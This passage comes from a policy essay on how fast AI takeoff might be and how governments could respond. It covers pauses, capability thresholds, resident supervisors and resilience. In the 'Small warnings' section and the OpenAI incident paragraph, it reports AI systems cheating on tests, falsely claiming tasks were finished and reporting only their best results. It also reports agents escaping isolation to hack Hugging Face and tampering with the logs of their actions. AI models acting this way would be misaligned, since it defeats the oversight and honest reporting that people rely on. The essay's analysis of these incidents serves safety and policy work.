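The objection shows that an assessment written largely by AI is a poor basis for deploying a stronger model. Safety wouldn't necessarily be better off without AI doing research, though, since people working alone couldn't keep up with a very fast takeoff. Bowkis and colleagues suggest useful tests that don't require a powerful system. One is to give an AI the records of research projects completed after its training data ends, and see whether it can continue the work as well as people did. In another, one team hides errors in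 a collection of research papers while a second team, with AI help, tries to find them.

### Small warnings from 2026

Kulveit expected weaker systems to give researchers visible, clumsy examples of misbehaviour, and AIs doing research have provided some. In the April experiment, one AI noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. On a coding task, an AI ran the code to see whether it worked instead of getting the model to predict this. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries.

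The company later learned that Claude could also cheat by taking test answers from a remote server and by reporting only its best results. In the August study, a monitoring agent read each method before Claude ran it. Claude Opus 4.8 also searched about 1,600 transcripts for cheating and found attempts in 39 of them (2.4%). Rates are much higher when a task can't be done honestly. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, while GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time.

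Anthropic looked for cheating more systematically after learning about these episodes, so they have worked as warnings for researchers. They aren't warning shots in the full sense, since the cheating stayed inside experiments and did no serious harm. Anthropic also responded mainly by trying to detect cheating, which is easier than training a model that isn't inclined to cheat. The company is cautiously optimistic that it caught most attempts, because Opus 4.8's misbehaviour still tends to show in its written reasoning, but it warns that this may not be true of future models.

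Researchers could measure how much the monitor misses by planting known examples of cheating among the transcripts. If the monitor found only half of them, the real rate in the August study would be nearer 5%. Repeating this with each new model would help show whether a falling rate meant the models were cheating less or only hiding it better.

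## How the expected shape of takeoff changes policy and preparation

AI can speed up some safety research, but it can't do much to speed up legislation. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and that even superintelligence might not make this much faster. People who expect a sudden or very fast takeoff therefore want companies and governments to act before it starts. Those who expect a slower one put more weight on institutions that can change as AI improves.

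### Stopping before the rise

Christiano wants AI companies to pause further algorithmic progress until they can secure their weights and research secrets, according to Patel's summary of the November interview. (A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model.) He expects companies to lose control of their systems at some point in a rapid intelligence explosion, and by then the risk of theft could make slowing down too dangerous. He also doubts that companies assess risk well enough to notice when things start to go wrong.

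A pause on algorithmic research could prevent a software intelligence explosion, but limits on new chips alone could not. A rival who stole a better training method could use it on chips they already owned.

Mowshowitz describes a pause that is harder to end because alignment must be ready as well as security. Experts can test security by trying to break in, so companies could agree beforehand on what would end a pause for security alone. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a superintelligence will do as people ask, so a pause that waits for such a test might have no foreseeable end.

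The AI Futures Project reached a similar position in November. Lifland and colleagues say it is incredibly urgent to pause frontier development or substantially "pace" it, because companies aren't on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher and a misaligned one might build its own successors. Ideally, they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement like the one in the group's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario is deliberately optimistic, since it assumes the government does what the group recommends. He thinks writing it out is still useful, because many ambitious plans prove unworkable when someone goes through them in detail.

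Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI have drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would halt dangerous advances in AI capability until development can proceed without catastrophic risk. People would keep access to current, safe AI applications.

These plans work only if rivals stop too. The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse suggest in their Forethought paper that the leading country could instead build a large lead, then use it to proceed more cautiously when progress is fastest. To keep others from racing, it would promise to share power and benefits with them afterwards. But trying to build a large lead could itself provoke a race. Kokotajlo and Erdil, who disagree about much else, agreed on Patel's podcast that America should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will require a global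 treaty.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest something almost opposite to Christiano's proposal: faster algorithmic progress now would leave less room for improvement later, so the software feedback loop would run out sooner and the peak rate of change would be lower. This could work if full automation of AI research were many years away. If it is only a year or two away, there isn't time to use up much of that room, and faster progress would mainly make the explosion happen sooner. Their paper came out in March 2025, when most forecasters expected full automation to take longer.

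### Limits that bind when progress is fast

Ord lists possible restrictions on recursive self-improvement without choosing among them: careful monitoring, meaningful human control, limits on capability gains per month, enforced pauses at certain capability levels, and bans on some approaches. Companies could adopt these themselves, or legislatures could require them.

Unlike stopping now, enforced pauses would delay development only slightly if takeoff turns out to be gradual. If developers had to wait three months each time their models passed a threshold, and the thresholds were two years apart at today's pace, the pauses would add three months to every two years of development.

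| Pace of progress | Time between thresholds | Time including the pause | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 104 weeks | 117 weeks | 12.5% |
| 10 times today's | 10.4 weeks | 23.4 weeks | 125% |
| 50 times today's | 2.1 weeks | 15.1 weeks | 625% |

A rule that requires a pause at each threshold barely affects a gradual takeoff but slows a very fast one a great deal, and nobody has to predict which will happen. The thresholds do have to be close enough together, because a model that passed several of them in one training run would trigger only one pause, and by then the model would already exist.

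A speed limit also adjusts itself in this way, but compliance is harder to measure. Anthropic's capability index has recently gained about 2.4 points a month, which is less than the margin of error on a single model's score. If that were the legal limit, a regulator couldn't reliably tell from one month's score that a company had advanced twice that fast. After six months the excess would be obvious, at more than 14 points, but an intelligence explosion could be mostly over by then. The limit would also have to cover unreleased models, since those are the ones that build their successors.

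### Supervisors inside the companies

In September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argued that governments should start preparing before anyone knows whether an intelligence explosion will happen. The paper has more than twenty authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that they all wrote in a personal capacity, so their involvement doesn't commit their companies to anything. Davidson and Eth are also co-authors, so the paper isn't independent of Forethought's case for an explosion.

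Chan and colleagues calculate that if published estimates of *r* hold and no other bottleneck appears, progress will be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. A legislature that began work on the day of full automation could easily finish too late. They therefore want governments to prepare powers in advance and use them as evidence comes in.

Preparation includes collecting that evidence. Existing mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI that companies use in their own research or don't specify which indicators to report. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies send governments and auditors standard reports on how much research AI does, how quickly algorithms become more efficient, how companies decide to widen AI's role, and what goes wrong with internal systems. Companies would also report how they divide research spending among people,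 experiments and running AI researchers, which outsiders now have to guess.

Regulators could struggle with the number of AI incidents. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models did something outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most aren't known to have caused real-world harm, so a regulator would need a good way to find the few that matter.

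Chan and colleagues also suggest placing independent auditors or supervisors inside some companies, modeled on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors. This would be especially useful in a fast takeoff. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks. If progress were ten times faster, those eleven weeks would contain about two years' worth of progress at today's pace. A resident supervisor could follow the research as it happened and, with the right legal powers, give the government the kind of evidence that Anthropic had METR redact.

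The paper also proposes ways to intervene in a takeoff, since detecting one doesn't slow it. Governments could make continued development conditional on safety measures, or limit how far capabilities may rise in a given period, which GovAI's summary of the paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, calls a speed limit. Data centre operators could prepare to pause particular research workloads, and companies could run some automated research on networks not connected to the internet.

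The last of these proposals responds to an incident earlier in 2026, when OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal AI agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. This came much closer to a warning shot than the cheating in Anthropic's alignment experiments. Stan reports that OpenAI has since paused training of its most capable models, so at least one leading company has been willing to pause.

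New powers would carry their own risks. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow research at every company except the one it favours. A rule that applies automatically at a published threshold would be harder to misuse this way than an official's power to decide case by case, but easier for companies to work around.

### The cost of pausing too soon

Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Patel subtitles the conversation with Kokotajlo "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A pause needs public support, and support that depends on warnings about future systems may fade if nothing visibly goes wrong. People who felt misled might then refuse a second pause when the danger was much closer. Researchers would also spend the first pause studying weaker models and would probably learn less from them.

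This argument assumes that people will still be able to pause later, and Christiano's worry about theft is a reason to doubt that. Suppose there is a 20% chance each quarter that a theft or a rival's breakthrough makes a pause impossible. The chance that a pause is still possible after a year is then 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 41%, so waiting would be worthwhile only if a pause a year from now would do at least 2.4 times as much good as one today. That could be true if the Hugging Face incident and others like it rapidly changed public opinion. Companies can keep a pause possible for longer by improving their security now.

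A pause would also delay medical cures and other benefits. Longtermists usually care less about a year's delay than about even a small change in the risk of losing the whole future, but the delay would harm people who are ill now. AI development might also be hard to restart. In the pseudonymous LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on investors' momentum, so a pause would probably cause an AI winter. The post gives little reason to expect this from a pause on algorithms alone, which would leave companies free to sell the models they already have.

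Governments can prepare to slow AI development without slowing it yet. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement*). OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages in support. Such a letter is easier to agree on than a pause, partly because it leaves open what "pacing" means and who would decide when to start.

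The following month, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) set out 23 "low-regret" recommendations, meaning that governments should be glad to have adopted them even if no explosion comes. Erdil's argument is much weaker against measures like these than against an immediate pause. But if nobody has agreed to use a mechanism for slowing or stopping AI development, it could fail for political reasons when it is needed.

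### Institutions that adapt

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They chart views about AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a new capability and its effects. People who take only the potential seriously expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues think people should take both seriously.

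In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI is transformative but still "normal", like electricity and the internet, rather than something like a separate species. In their November essay, they announce a research organisation whose topics will include the prospects of recursive self-improvement, so their case for adaptation doesn't depend on dismissing it.

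Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences that includes alignment but centres on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They call resilience the most neglected part today. They also think institutions provide stability in a turbulent period but need serious reform. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, recounts their example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to redesign the trials instead of treating the delay as proof that AI won't matter much.

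Preparation could also start with critical infrastructure. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core functioning of American infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. A power company that relied on one AI model for its daily operations, for example, would need a tested way to supply electricity without it. Such a backup would help in an accident or an attack, whether AI progress was gradual or sudden.

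Bottlenecks don't slow harm and protection equally, though. AI could help to design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by copying itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient. Chan and colleagues use this example to argue that AI may accelerate some threats faster than the defences against them. (In cybersecurity, where both sides work mostly with software, the defence might keep up.) Even if Kapoor and colleagues are right that AI will take decades to transform hospitals, a dangerous virus could still arrive within a few years. Fast AI progress therefore makes resilience more urgent, because defences that depend on factories and trained staff have to be in place before a threat arrives.

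Slow institutions also do little to slow research inside an AI company, so adaptation elsewhere is a poor substitute for visibility into the companies.

### Losing influence gradually

A slow takeoff could still leave people with little say over the future. Jan Kulveit, who doubted in 2022 that well-behaved individual systems would be enough, developed this argument with colleagues in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). As Forethought summarises it, AI could make human participation increasingly unnecessary to governments, economies and cultures. People would lose most of their influence by voluntarily handing over tasks that AI did better, without any AI having to scheme or seize power.

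Suppose that every year officials hand a tenth of their remaining decisions to AI. Each step looks sensible and resembles the one before, but after twenty years people make only 12% of the decisions. Competition would make the handover hard to stop, because a government that insisted on human judgement might fall behind one that didn't. Leaders who no longer needed people as soldiers, officials or taxpayers would also have less reason to listen to them.

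Pauses and capability thresholds offer little protection here, because the danger comes from how people use AI and could continue even if AI stopped improving. Some forms of adaptation could increase the danger. Chan and colleagues want governments to bring AI into policymaking so they can respond faster, and MacAskill and Moorhouse want officials working in sensitive areas to have access to the best models. Both ideas would help in a fast takeoff, but they also hand more of a government's thinking to AI.

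A government could reduce this risk by deciding in advance which powers must stay with people and checking that people can still use them. For instance, it could have officials regularly make a sample of decisions without AI, and measure how often people who overrule the AI get their way. The argument is uncertain because voters could use AI to watch their governments more closely, and Chan and colleagues want citizens to have AI tools for that purpose. But a smooth rise in capability does not guarantee that people will keep their influence.

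### What can wait for better AI

Some problems besides alignment need attention now, because they will arrive before AI can help with them or because the best opportunity to address them will have passed by the time it can. A sceptic might say that only alignment needs attention, since a misaligned superintelligence will take over and make the other problems irrelevant, while an aligned one can solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think leaving problems for AI to solve is often good advice. For example, there is limited value in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it much faster.

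| Problem | When to work on it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for new drugs by hand | Later | AI will soon far outpace the effort |
| Nanotechnology | Mostly later | It will probably arrive late in the explosion |
| People using AI to seize power | Now | They could succeed before superintelligence exists, and then control it |
| Rules on owning resources in space | Now | The next agreement could set the pattern for decades |
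| A deal between rivals to share power | Now | The winner will have no reason to agree afterwards |
| Settling other star systems | Agree now to wait | Better AI could help people decide how to do it |

They expect the danger from power-seeking people to come before the danger of AI takeover. People in high positions need less help to seize power, so they could do it with less capable AI. By the time a superintelligence could advise on restoring the balance of power, it would be working for the people who had seized control.

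A deal between rivals to share power depends on neither side knowing who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. If, for illustration, the value of a share is its square root, the guaranteed 20% is worth 0.45 and the gamble is worth 0.20 on average. Once one side has won, it can keep everything, which is worth 1, so it no longer has a reason to share.

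Such a deal also has to be enforceable, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that credible promises are very hard to make. They hope AI can help, for example by verifying that each side's automated military obeys a treaty. But that help may arrive only once it is clear who is winning, which is a good reason to work on verification early, as Chan and colleagues also recommend.

Which problems need work now and which can wait depends partly on takeoff speed. In a slow takeoff, moderately capable AI might advise negotiators for years before anyone gains a decisive lead, so some problems could safely wait. In a fast takeoff, a treaty that takes three years to negotiate has to be well under way before takeoff begins. The people in office at the start will also make most of the decisions, since political terms usually last for years.

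To stop people from getting used to each small advance, MacAskill and Moorhouse propose agreeing on a trigger point, such as the day AI has automated half of machine learning researchers' work. That level of automation is no longer a remote possibility. GovAI reports that in August 2026 AI did 26% of Anthropic's internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. This measure differs from the proposed trigger, but anyone who wants a trigger point to give early warning should define it soon.

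### Choosing before the shape is known

More data may not settle which model of takeoff is right. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that each side makes different assumptions about how AI research works and so can read the same evidence differently. CSET still recommends preparing now. Governments will probably have to divide their efforts while the shape of takeoff is unknown.

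Suppose a government can fund only one of two programmes, monitoring or better security. Monitoring would cut the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points if takeoff is gradual, because people would have time to act on what they see, but by nothing if it is sudden. Better security would cut the risk by 1 point either way. If *q* is the probability of a sudden takeoff, monitoring cuts the risk by 2(1 − *q*) points on average, so it is the better choice only if *q* is below 50%.

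For policy purposes, a smooth takeoff counts as sudden if it moves faster than the government can respond. Erdil puts the chance of an explosion within three years at 10–20%, which would favour monitoring, while Kokotajlo puts it at over 50%, which would favour security.

A third hypothetical programme, an emergency plan for halting automated research, would cut the risk by 6 points if takeoff is sudden. It would add nothing if takeoff is gradual, because the government could then make the same plan later.

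| Chance of a sudden takeoff | Monitoring | Security | Emergency plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.7 points | 1 point | 0.9 points |
| 30% | 1.4 points | 1 point | 1.8 points |
| 50% | 1 point | 1 point | 3 points |
| 60% | 0.8 points | 1 point | 3.6 points |

If the probability of a sudden takeoff, *q*, is 30%, a gradual takeoff is more than twice as likely, but the emergency plan is still the best choice. Early work does more good if takeoff is sudden, because there will be no chance to do it later. In this example, the plan beats monitoring whenever *q* is above 25%.

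This result depends on the plan working. If an untested plan had a one-in-three chance of success, it would be worth 2 points in a sudden takeoff instead of 6. With a 30% chance of a sudden takeoff, its average value would fall to 0.6, the lowest of the three. Someone who thinks that almost nothing done beforehand would help in a sudden takeoff should therefore prepare mainly for a gradual one, even if a sudden one is more likely.

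Programmes can also make one another more effective. Suppose the emergency plan cuts the risk by 6 points if AI companies have good security, but by only 2 if they don't, because a thief could carry on the research elsewhere. At 30%, monitoring is the best single programme, at 1.4 points. But if the government can afford two, security and the emergency plan together are worth 2.8 points, compared with 2.4 for monitoring and security. Christiano gives a similar reason for putting security first. Monitoring would also help officials decide when to use the plan. The example leaves out this benefit, which could make all three programmes worth paying for.
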